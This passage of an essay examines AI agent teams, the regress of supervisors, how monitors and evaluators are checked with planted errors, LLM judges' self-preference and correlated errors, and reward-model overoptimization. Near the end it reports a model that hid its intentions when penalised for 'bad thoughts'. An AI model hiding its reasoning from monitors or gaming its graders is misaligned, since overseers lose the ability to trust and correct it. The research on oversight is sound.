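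Cemri and colleagues' percentages describe fault labels. A run can contain several faults, and the labels don't show which one caused the task to fail, so better checking would not necessarily prevent 17 per cent of the failures. The percentages also depend on the mix of systems. AG2 supplied 597 of the runs, while three other systems supplied only thirty each. In a test, o1 found 77 per cent of the faults that the experts had labelled.

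People and models may both miss many faults. *MASIF* (2026) used a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to look for less obvious faults in 1,828 runs, including 165 of Magentic-One. The model found 383 faults in the Magentic-One runs, although 52 of those runs had succeeded. Two people then checked a sample of 45 runs from the whole collection and found another 21 faults, but both noticed only five of these.

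Some systems also fail when selecting agents. AgentVerse asks a language model to recruit a team by listing the agents it wants in a particular format. *MASLab* (2025) examined a case where AgentVerse did unusually badly with a fairly small model, and found that on two of three tests, more than half of the failures came from output in the wrong format. Selection may be harder when agents keep their information private, for instance because they work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "undiscovered capability" and "wording-driven discovery" among the failures in such systems that have no equivalent in Cemri and colleagues' list. Magentic-One's orchestrator also relies on written descriptions of its agents, so a poor description could lead it to overlook the right agent.

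### When an orchestrator helps

The records of failures don't show whether a single agent would have done better. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams directly. They tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, each working alone and in four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and overall computing budget. In one kind of team, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results.

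| Task | One agent | Team with orchestrator | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The difference between the first and last rows comes mainly from how well the task divides. To assess a company merger, one agent can read the news while another reads the official filings and a third studies the effect on operations. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent takes three steps: it looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and used part of its budget on messages between them, although looking up the recipe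 took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

The other kinds of team followed the same pattern on these two tasks. Agents that debated one another raised the financial score to 60.9 per cent but scored only 33.2 per cent in Minecraft. Agents that worked separately and pooled their answers did worst in Minecraft, at 17.0 per cent. Debating teams did slightly better than orchestrated ones on office tasks and web research.

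Kim and colleagues emphasise another pattern, in which teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. They derive this threshold from a statistical model in which the effect of adding agents depends on 0.040 − 0.236B, where B is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's success rate is above the average. The expression is zero when B is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent.

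This threshold is uncertain because the 0.040 has a margin of error from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true break-even point could be well above or below 45 per cent. The 0.236 is also less secure when the analysis accounts for all the results coming from just six sets of tasks. Some results don't fit the threshold. OpenAI's models scored 46.5 per cent alone on financial analysis, which is above it, but 79 per cent with an orchestrator. Scores on the command-line tasks were well below it, yet the orchestrator lowered them. How a task divides seems a better guide to whether an orchestrator will help than how well one agent does alone.

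Kim and colleagues also report that errors grow 17.2-fold when agents work separately and only 4.4-fold with an orchestrator. They derived these figures from the records of each run, as estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Failure rates differed much less. Across all six sets of tasks, single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the time, teams with an orchestrator 53.7 per cent, and agents that worked separately 63.0 per cent. So the orchestrator seems to have prevented most of the harm of splitting up the work, but on average it didn't make a team better than one agent.

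Coordination also takes much more effort in larger teams. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and a team with an orchestrator took about 28. From the trend in their data, Kim and colleagues predict about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a more favourable result for building web applications, where each agent processed the least text, on average, in teams of about eight. But the total amount of text processed kept rising as the teams grew, and a lower average doesn't show that the applications were any better.

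### Many agents or one capable model

Supporters of modular systems argue that these systems are easier to build and change. According to Fourney and colleagues, a developer can improve WebSurfer without thinking about how Coder works, and can add or remove an agent without rewriting the others. Each agent can use the cheapest model that does its job well. The orchestrator chooses among four agents instead of dozens of separate actions, which may be easier for a language model. Fourney and colleagues also believe the multi-agent design is one of the main reasons for Magentic-One's performance, and point out that most of the other leading systems on their tests used several agents. But their experiments removed parts of a team and did not compare it with a single agent that had all the same tools, a comparison they leave to future research.

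Supporters of a single agent argue that splitting work among several agents also splits the information. One agent keeps the whole history of a task in its memory, whereas the members of a team have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of it. Cemri and colleagues give an example in which one agent knew what format a username had to have but did not tell the agent trying to log in, which failed repeatedly. The company Cognition advised against teams of agents in a 2025 post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, writes that experience with coding agents had by then made clear that several agents were the wrong tool for focused coding. Kim and colleagues' results on software repair support his view, since all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent.

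Part of this disagreement is about budgets. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, so each agent in a team of four sharing them equally would have had only 1,200, including messages. Magentic-One makes dozens of calls to a language model on most tasks, and a single task can cost several dollars. Magentic-One also compared better with its competitors on hard tasks than on easy ones, perhaps because planning and tracking progress take a fixed amount of effort that is only worthwhile on long tasks. Kim and colleagues' study is good evidence about how to use a small budget, but weaker evidence about what a team could achieve with a large one.

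The two sides also expect different things from better models. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mingyan Gao and colleagues, which found that the benefits of several agents shrink as models improve. Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models will be enough, because a badly run organisation can fail even when its people are very capable. Both could be right, because a stronger model will need less help with today's tasks, but people will also give it longer tasks with more parts that can proceed separately. Kim and colleagues' strongest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. The team checked newer models only on web research, where the ranking of the designs stayed much the same.

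Minsky's theory doesn't favour either single-agent or multi-agent systems, because a single model with a browser, a programming tool and a way to ask for help also has several methods to switch between and must detect when the current one has failed. It lacks a separate process with its own memory to detect that failure, although in Magentic-One, a multi-agent system, the orchestrator that judges the team's progress also wrote the plan.

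## The argument that every supervisor needs a supervisor

If Magentic-One's orchestrator misjudges the team's progress, no other agent has the job of correcting it. A designer could add an agent to check the orchestrator, but that agent would make mistakes too, so it would seem to need its own checker. This regress of supervisors applies to Minsky's critics as much as to AI agents, and it can seem to prove that no system of fallible parts can be reliable.

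### Five premises that cannot all be true

Let a supervisor be anything that detects and corrects a process's mistakes. The argument then rests on five premises about a reliable system:

1. A fallible process needs a supervisor, so every fallible process in the system has one.
2. Every supervisor is a fallible process.
3. Nothing supervises itself.
4. There are finitely many processes.
5. Supervision does not run in circles. If an editor supervises a writer, the writer does not supervise the editor, either directly or through other people.

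The five premises can't all be true of a system that contains even one fallible process. In a newspaper with a staff of ten, for example, a writer makes mistakes, so she has a supervisor, who must be someone else. This second person, the editor, makes mistakes too, so he also has a supervisor. This can't be the editor himself, and it can't be the writer, because that would make a circle. So it is a third person, who needs a fourth, and so on. Each new supervisor must be someone not yet in the chain, and after the tenth person nobody is left. The same reasoning works for a staff of any finite size.

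Giving up the premise about circles removes the contradiction. Suppose the writer reads the editor's changes before publication and corrects any that are wrong. The other four premises still hold, because both people are fallible, each has a supervisor, neither supervises themselves, and there are only two of them. This shows that the arrangement is possible, but not that it works well. If the writer and the editor both believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the mistake will reach the readers.

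Rejecting any one of the other premises would also block the argument. The chain could end with a supervisor that never makes mistakes, a process that corrects itself, or one whose mistakes don't need correcting. If there were infinitely many supervisors, the chain would not have to end.

### Adding levels, and who is in control

In *B-Brains*, Minsky sees no reason to stop at two levels. He suggests that a C-brain could supervise the B-brain, "and so on".

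A C-brain could correct some of B's mistakes. Suppose B keeps interrupting A while A adds a column of numbers, and A goes back to adding each time. C could detect this pattern and suppress B without any concept of numbers. But the pattern would be the same if A were stuck on one number and B were right to interrupt. C has access only to B's workings, so it has even less information about the column than B does. Another level helps only if it has information that the levels below it lack or do not use.

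Minsky doesn't explain where the series ends. An endless series would avoid the contradiction, but no brain or computer has room for infinitely many supervisors. If the series ends, the highest level might seem to be in charge of the whole mind.

Minsky (2005) argues in *The Self* against giving any one part of the mind that much control. A Way to Think that controlled how the mind assigns credit could keep rewarding itself and grow without limit. A resource that controlled pleasure and pain might make a person starve or never sleep. Minsky also compares the mind to a company and describes a "Pinnacle Paradox", in which a chief executive understands the organisation less as it grows and has to trust subordinates' decisions more. If the mind worked the same way, its highest supervisor would have the most power while knowing the least about what it supervised.

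But Minsky also thinks a mind needs some larger organisation, because no small part of it could know enough to make good decisions in every situation. He concludes that brains evolved a balance between too much central control and too little. He suggests this may be why they have many partly separate systems, and that limits on how far a mind can examine itself may have been an advantage.

This is a reasonable description of the dilemma, but it doesn't tell a designer how much control to put in one place. The balance can also fail. Minsky writes that if the machinery behind the critics and selectors broke down, the rest of the mind might become a disorganised cloud of inactive resources or get stuck in a single way of thinking. The machinery that normally responds to such trouble would itself be broken.

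A programmer in one of the draft's dialogues objects that a single error can stop a large program. Minsky replies that human thinking may well crash several times a second, and that people rarely notice because the mind quickly switches to another way of thinking while it repairs or replaces the part that failed. On this view, a fallible process may need a substitute more than a supervisor. Minsky offers no evidence for how often this happens. A substitute also needs a signal to take over, and a process that has stopped is much easier to detect than one that is still running but giving wrong answers.

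### Whether simpler parts end the regress

Philosophers of mind know a similar regress. If you explain vision by saying that a little man in the head, a homunculus, looks at the images from the eyes, you then have to explain how he sees. Putting a smaller man inside his head doesn't help. Minsky quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's warning about such theories.

Dennett himself answers that the inner men are harmless if each is less intelligent than the one he helps to explain. A theorist can replace one clever homunculus with a committee of duller ones, and replace each of those in the same way, until the jobs are so simple that a machine could do them. Minsky's mental agents are simple enough to belong to the lowest committee.

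This explains competence well, because it shows how a system can do something intelligent although none of its smallest parts can. It is much less help in explaining correctness. Even if a mechanism counts repeated actions without error, a B-brain that relies on it will still interrupt A's addition, because the designer mistakenly treated repetition as a sign of trouble.

Simple supervisors have one advantage, since people can sometimes test them completely. A circuit that checks whether two eight-bit numbers are equal has only 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible inputs, and a computer can try them all almost instantly. Nobody could do this with a language model. A complete test of the circuit would come close to refuting the premise that every supervisor is fallible, but only for the question of whether two numbers match, and somebody still has to choose the right numbers to compare.

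### When more thought is not worth its cost

The premise that every fallible process needs a supervisor is doubtful too, because some mistakes do too little harm to justify the effort of finding them. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this trade-off, called rational metareasoning, around 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the value of a computation. It is the improvement a system can expect in its decision if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved.

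One of the problems in the paper is to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city has a cost, and so does leaving people in a city that the tornado then damages badly. Suppose a planner has made a provisional decision and could run one more forecast for $1 million. If there is a 0.3 chance that the forecast will lead to a better decision, worth $5 million, then in millions of dollars the forecast is worth

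0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5.

She should run it. If the chance is only 0.1, the value is 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5, and she should stop and act on the decision she has. The two choices are equally good when the chance is 0.2.

A planner who follows such a rule can't go on thinking forever. *Selecting Computations* (2012) proves that, when every computation has the same cost, the best policy stops with probability one. The expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing the tornado's path in advance would improve the planner's decision by $5 million on average, and each forecast costs $1 million, a planner following the best policy would run at most five forecasts on average.

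Looking only one step ahead can make the planner stop too soon. Suppose she would change her mind only if two forecasts agreed. One forecast can't affect her decision, so it seems to be worth −$1 million. But if two forecasts have a 0.6 chance of producing the $5 million gain, running both is worth 0.6 × $5 million − $2 million = $1 million. *Selecting Computations* also proves that the one-step rule never recommends another computation when the best policy would stop.

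These rules depend on the planner's estimates, such as the 0.3. If her estimate is wrong, she may stop when she should continue. She could improve the estimate, but then she would have to decide how much time to spend on it. Making such decisions also costs money. If working out whether to run the forecast cost $0.6 million, that would exceed the $0.5 million the forecast was worth.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how a system should divide its resources between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it. This is simplest when the higher-level decision takes a small, constant amount of time, because the system can then set that time aside in advance. The regress stops there because the rule for making that decision is fixed, so nothing in the system will detect whether the rule is bad.

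A sensible decision to stop thinking also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The planner may be right not to pay for another forecast and still evacuate the wrong city. In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad says philosophers usually respond to the regress of decisions about decisions by weakening the standards of rationality or by judging an action by the quality of the thinking that produced it. He defends a third response, which keeps decisions separate from decisions about decisions. This seems the most useful for thinking about supervisors, because a system can have a good rule for when to check its work and still do the work badly.

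### Lipman's proof about deciding how to decide

Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to describe people who can't work out the best action. Some assumed that a person chooses the best procedure for deciding, given the time and effort that thinking takes. Others found this inconsistent, since someone who can't find the best action presumably can't find the best procedure either.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) defends the approach. In one of its examples, a person can take $100 or an unknown amount, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The number is written in front of him, so he has all the information he needs, but he doesn't know what it implies. He can choose at once or try to compute the answer first. He may also be unsure whether his calculator can handle the computation, so he can also look for a better method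 in a book, though he can be unsure about the book too.

Let O be a set of options, U(O) the person's uncertainty about those options, and D(U(O)) all the ways in which he could act or reduce that uncertainty. Lipman looks for a set that satisfies

O = D(U(O)).

This is a fixed point, meaning that adding another level changes nothing, because every way to reduce the person's uncertainty about his options is already one of those options.

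Lipman proves that a fixed point exists, provided there is some limit, possibly a very large infinite one, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can reveal. Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are generally not enough to reach it, even combined. For example, a procedure might begin with a computation from level 1, continue with one that first becomes possible at level 2, then one from level 3, and so on without end. No finite level contains the whole procedure, so it becomes an option only after all the finite levels are in place, and it then adds new uncertainty. Lipman therefore continues the series beyond the finite levels, using transfinite numbers. Because the number of different courses any procedure can take is limited, a long enough series eventually passes that limit and reaches a fixed point. The finite levels suffice under stricter assumptions, for example that each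 computation has finitely many possible results, draws on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and belongs to a procedure with a limited number of steps.

So an economist can consistently describe a person of limited intelligence as choosing what seems best among all his options, including every way to think further. The person doesn't have to reason through the levels, because they are steps in the economist's construction. The option that seems best to him may still be badly wrong. Lipman says his proof does not show how to construct the right set of options for a particular person.

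This limits the result's usefulness to a designer of supervisors. The result allows a description to have infinitely many levels, but a machine has to run each of its supervisors. Lipman also points out that no procedure can resolve uncertainty about itself. That supports the premise that nothing supervises itself, at least if supervising means removing all doubt about whether the process works.

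### Guards who watch each other

Minsky warned in 1986 that if A and B watch each other too closely, "the entire system might become unstable". He gave no example, but suppose a newspaper has room for 800 words, and the writer and the editor each notice that an article has 900. Each cuts a hundred words at the same time, which leaves 700. Each then sees that the article is too short and adds a hundred, which brings it back to 900.

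The writer and editor could avoid this by taking turns, or by giving the editor the final word on length. But then the writer can't correct the editor if he miscounts. The circle becomes more stable by turning back into a chain for decisions about length, with the editor unsupervised at the top.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) takes a more hopeful view of circular supervision. Responding to the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who would guard the guards, he imagines one guard who watches a treasure, a second who watches the first, and a third who watches the second. The first guard also watches the third, so three guards are enough for everyone to be watched. Hurwicz adds the condition that watching must succeed in making the watched guard truthful. The arrangement depends heavily on this condition, because the three guards could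 also agree to divide the treasure.

The police have power over citizens, elected supervisors have power over the police, and citizens can close the circle by voting out supervisors who tolerate police corruption. The threat of losing office gives the supervisors a selfish reason to control the police. Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Higher officials stopped this with a sting operation. He thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, because the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame, but it still ended the chain of dishonest guardians.

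Hurwicz also offers other ways to end the chain. Some people, whom he calls "intervenors", have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to influence others. Some rules need no human guard, as when spikes at the exit of a car park slash the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way. He doesn't claim that such methods always work, and he cites the prohibition of alcohol as a law that nobody enforced effectively.

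Hurwicz's guardians fail because they are dishonest, whereas a critic in a computer program usually fails because it is mistaken. An honest judge may need no guard against bribery, but she can still misunderstand the evidence. Voters can only punish failures they find out about. Hurwicz shows that a chain of supervisors can end when somebody near the top wants the right result, but that person must also be able to recognise it.

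### Testing a monitor with planted violations

David Rahman, another economist, proposed a way to check a monitor without repeating all of the monitor's work. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who has no time to count the money in the till, so she pays Bob to compare it with the bills every night. If she pays Bob a fixed wage, he can say that all is well without counting. If she pays him a bonus whenever he reports missing money, he can report it every night, even when none is missing.

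Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch on those nights and no mismatch on the others. Ann knows which report is right because she decided whether to take money, but Bob can find out only by counting.

Suppose Bob would pay $10 to avoid the effort of counting, and Ann takes money on one night in five. She pays him $15 for correctly reporting no mismatch and $60 for correctly reporting one.

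| What Bob does | Average pay per night | Cost of effort | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports the truth | 0.8 × $15 + 0.2 × $60 = $24 | $10 | $14 |
| Always reports no mismatch | 0.8 × $15 = $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Always reports a mismatch | 0.2 × $60 = $12 | $0 | $12 |

Bob does best by counting, but the reward for catching a planted theft has to rise as the thefts become rarer. If Ann took money on only one night in a hundred, she would have to pay $1,200 for each correct report of a mismatch to keep the last row of the table at $12.

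Many organisations already do something similar. According to Rahman, the American airport security agency adds images of bombs to its baggage inspectors' screens. Police departments have dropped wallets containing marked money near their own officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the images that workers judge include some whose quality is already known.

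If a waiter steals $20 on a night when Ann has taken nothing, Bob loses his wage for honestly reporting the mismatch. The contract works in Rahman's example because the other employees behave as Ann wishes, so her own secret withdrawals explain every mismatch. Where real violations are common, she would have to investigate Bob's unexpected reports before refusing to pay him, or she would teach him to report only the thefts she had planted.

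Rahman also explains why the monitor's own evasions need not lead to an endless regress. Bob may find an easier way to count. If the easier method could give a different report from proper counting, Ann can design tests and payments that make it unattractive. If it would always give the same report, whatever the other employees did, it detects theft just as well, and Ann has no reason to object. The same reasoning applies if Bob later finds an even easier method. If he has finitely many methods, the process must end at one he can't improve on without Ann being able to detect the difference. The published version, *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012), characterises exactly when a contract of this kind can give monitors the right incentives.

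The device fails if Bob learns which nights are tests. Rahman also imagines an owner who secretly asks a worker to be idle now and then, to see whether a monitor reports it. If the worker tells the monitor about this, neither has to make any effort. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, analyse a similar problem, in which a criminal can bribe an investigator to destroy evidence. They find that it can help to vary the investigator's rewards at random and let only the investigator know them, because the criminal then can't tell how large a bribe he has to offer. Whether random rewards are the best choice depends on what each side already knows.

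A diagnostic critic or an evaluator has no wage to lose, but designers can still measure it with planted errors, as McAleese and colleagues did with CriticGPT. If an evaluator finds 90 of 100 planted bugs, it misses about 10 per cent of similar bugs, give or take six percentage points. The person who plants a bug knows where it is, so she can reliably check the evaluator on that case without being better than it at finding bugs. However, she can plant only the kinds of error she can think of, and the evaluator may do worse on others.

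### The arithmetic of stacked checks

Since no single critic catches everything, a designer might use several and reject work if any of them objects. If three critics each miss 10 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, only 0.1 per cent of errors (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) will get past all three.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of errors are invisible to all three critics, perhaps because the critics learned from the same examples. Each critic still misses 10 per cent overall. Together they miss about 5 per cent, fifty times as many as before, and adding more critics of the same kind can't bring that below 5 per cent.

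Every additional critic also rejects some good work. The last column of the table assumes that each critic wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good work, independently of the others.

| Critics, any of which can veto | Errors missed if misses are independent | Errors missed if 5% are invisible to all | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
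| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 22.6% |

The value of another critic depends on how many more faulty programs it catches and how many more good ones it rejects. Suppose the critics review a thousand programs, a hundred of which are faulty. If the critics miss faults independently, adding a third critic to two catches about 0.9 more faulty programs on average, but also rejects about 41 more good ones. The third critic is worth adding only if letting a faulty program through does more than 45 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. If 5 per cent of faults are invisible to all the critics, the third catches only about 0.25 more faulty programs on average, and the harm must be more than 160 times as great.

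A designer could instead require two of the three critics to object. If their mistakes were independent, this rule would reject only 0.7 per cent of good work but miss 2.8 per cent of errors. If the same 5 per cent of errors were invisible to all three critics, it would miss about 5.8 per cent. A majority vote therefore saves much good work, but it can't catch errors that none of the critics can detect.

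But shared mistakes reduce false alarms. If three critics all wrongly rejected the same pieces of good work, together they would reject 5 per cent of it instead of 14. A designer who sees that the critics seldom disagree may therefore think they are working well, even though they catch little more than one would.

Minsky made the point qualitatively in his draft chapter on the levels of mental activity, where he compares reasoning to a chain that becomes weaker with every link and notes that people often pause to add more evidence before they take the next step. He thinks people combine several methods in everyday problems because each has different faults. Combining methods helps because their faults differ. A critic that runs a program and one that reads its code are likely to share fewer blind spots than two critics that both read the code, but only measurements can show how far the errors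 of any two critics are correlated.

### Where the chain stops

Designers can't build an endless chain of supervisors, so many systems end it with a fixed program, such as EM-ONE's root metacritic. In Magentic-One, the chain ends with the rule that more than two stalls lead to a new plan, since no agent is assigned to reconsider that number. This leaves one fallible process without a supervisor. That is sensible when the program is simple enough for people to test thoroughly beforehand, but testing won't show that the rule suits every task. For example, two stalls may be too few for a team that has to use a very slow website.

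Other systems end the chain with a test outside the model, such as running a program or checking a proposed solution against a formula. Such a test can be almost infallible about one narrow question. The compiler correctly accepted ChatDev's faulty chess program, because it checks only whether code compiles. Minsky describes a much harsher outside test for minds that question their own highest goals. Such a mind can't decide whether a goal is worthwhile unless it already knows what is worthwhile. He says that people learn to suppress these questions, and that evolution rather than reason determines who is left to ask them.

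The chain may also end with a person, who is fallible but can use knowledge that nobody put into the system. Her main limitation is time. If a system produces a thousand pieces of work, ten of them are faulty, and she checks twenty at random, she has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing any of the faulty ones. She could improve her chances by checking the pieces that the critics disagreed about, although this would not help with errors that all the critics missed. When she finds such an error, she can correct the piece of work and also change the fixed program or add a test for the error.

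## What tests of AI evaluators show

Several critics are better than one only if they miss different errors. A critic will also miss errors if it favours some of the work it judges. Researchers can measure both problems in language models by giving them cases where the right verdict is known.

### Whether evaluators favour their own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. All three tended to prefer their own.

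A model may prefer its own summaries because they really are better. But if both models in a pair judged by quality alone, the rates at which they chose their own summaries would add up to about 100 per cent. For example, if GPT-4 chose its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 would choose its own about 30 per cent of the time. In the experiment, the two rates added up to more than 100 per cent for each pair, so at least one model in each pair was favouring itself.

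GPT-4 could distinguish its own summaries from those by people and other models 73.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. When further training changed how well GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries, their preference for them changed roughly in proportion. This suggests that models favour a text because they recognise it, though the researchers caution that a correlation can't prove it. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed 25 per cent of its choices and Llama 2 reversed 89 per cent. The researchers averaged over both orders, but a model whose choices depend so heavily on order may often be close to guessing.

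In 2025, other researchers instead used questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, and counted the cases where a model preferred its own wrong answer to a right one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a flaw in this test too. A model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, so it might choose a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

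They therefore added a control, replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much less often the judge voted for the replacement. The table gives some results from MMLU, with the middle column calculated by subtraction.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
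| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 43.2% | 42.3% | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 |

Without the control, all five models would seem to favour themselves. With it, only the first two clearly do, and each of those rows is based on fewer than sixty questions. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. For news summaries, the task in the original study, the result reversed, and GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. That reversal depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior, so it is less reliable than the results for questions with known answers.

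Self-preference therefore exists, but earlier studies exaggerated it. It remained in translation, instruction following and MMLU questions, and was generally stronger in larger models. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably reduce it. The control may also remove too much, because some of the comparison answers could come from models closely related to the judge, and the subtraction would then hide any bias towards them.

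### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A developer can avoid self-preference by having a different model judge the work, but that model will still miss an error it would have made itself.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. When two models were both wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. On the second, they did so 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for random choices.

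Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people would also tend to choose the same ones. Errors in the answer key would also increase agreement, since good models would choose the same right answer and the leaderboard would mark them all wrong. In either case, the agreement is still a problem for supervision, at least when the models' answer is truly wrong.

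Suppose a judge that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly is grading a model that answers 60 correctly. The judge accepts any answer that matches its own.

| Result | Questions | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | Right |
| Only the model right | 5 | Wrong |
| Only the judge right | 25 | Wrong |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | Right |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | Wrong |

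The judge misses nine of the model's 40 errors and gives it 64 marks instead of 60. If the judge and the model had agreed on only a third of the questions they both got wrong, the judge would have missed five errors. When Kim and colleagues used the leaderboard models as judges in this way, each judge tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially related ones. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

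Choosing a judge from another company helps, but not much. After adjusting for other characteristics, models from the same company agreed on their errors more often than models from different companies, by 2.2 points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 points on the second. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the measure adjusts for this:

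similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81 per cent of the time and both would choose the same wrong option about 0.3 per cent of the time, so they would be expected to agree on 81.3 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Models with independent errors would score 0 and identical models would score 1. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

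Nine AI judges then marked written answers from 39 models, using only their own knowledge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued.

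These results support using judges that differ from the model they supervise, provided the designer measures the difference on her own task. Being made by a different company is weak evidence of such a difference. The judges in both studies also relied only on what they had learned in training. A judge that can run programs, like OpenAI's newer code reviewer, may share fewer errors with the model it supervises, but neither study tested this.

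### What happens when a model trains against its critic

In these experiments, nobody had trained the models to write answers that the judge would rate highly. Developers commonly do train language models to write answers that a reward model scores highly. A reward model is an evaluator that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when this training goes too far. They needed far more judgments than they could get from people, so they used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human opinion. They trained other reward models on its judgments, as imperfect substitutes for it. They then improved a language model's score on a substitute, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With both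 methods, the gold-standard score rose at first, then fell even as the substitute's score kept rising.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for the reinforcement-learning version:

R = d(α − β log d)

R is the improvement in true quality. The distance d measures how far training has moved the model from its original behaviour. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it learned from. If α is 3 and β is 1, with natural logarithms, the curve looks like this:

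| Distance from the original model | Improvement in true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.1 |

The best place to stop training is at a distance of 7.4. Just beyond 20, the model is worse than it was before training. A developer who looks only at the reward model's score can't detect either point, because the score is still rising at both. She also needs a source of judgment that wasn't used in training, such as people's ratings of a sample of answers.

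The experiment used a model in place of people, whose real preferences may differ from the model's. But the same pattern appears in methods that train directly on examples of preferred answers, without a separate reward model. Models trained this way often write increasingly long answers, and the 2024 paper found that a penalty for length did not prevent the decline and might have made it worse. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality, so its results also depend on an evaluator. A better reward model can move the peak, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and his colleagues found no clear law for the effect of more preference data, which makes it hard to calculate how much data would be enough.

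A more recent case involved a critic that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and led it to hide its intentions. The company recommends against strong training pressure on written reasoning, so that the reasoning remains useful for monitoring. Its 2026 guidelines similarly advise against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders used in training, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

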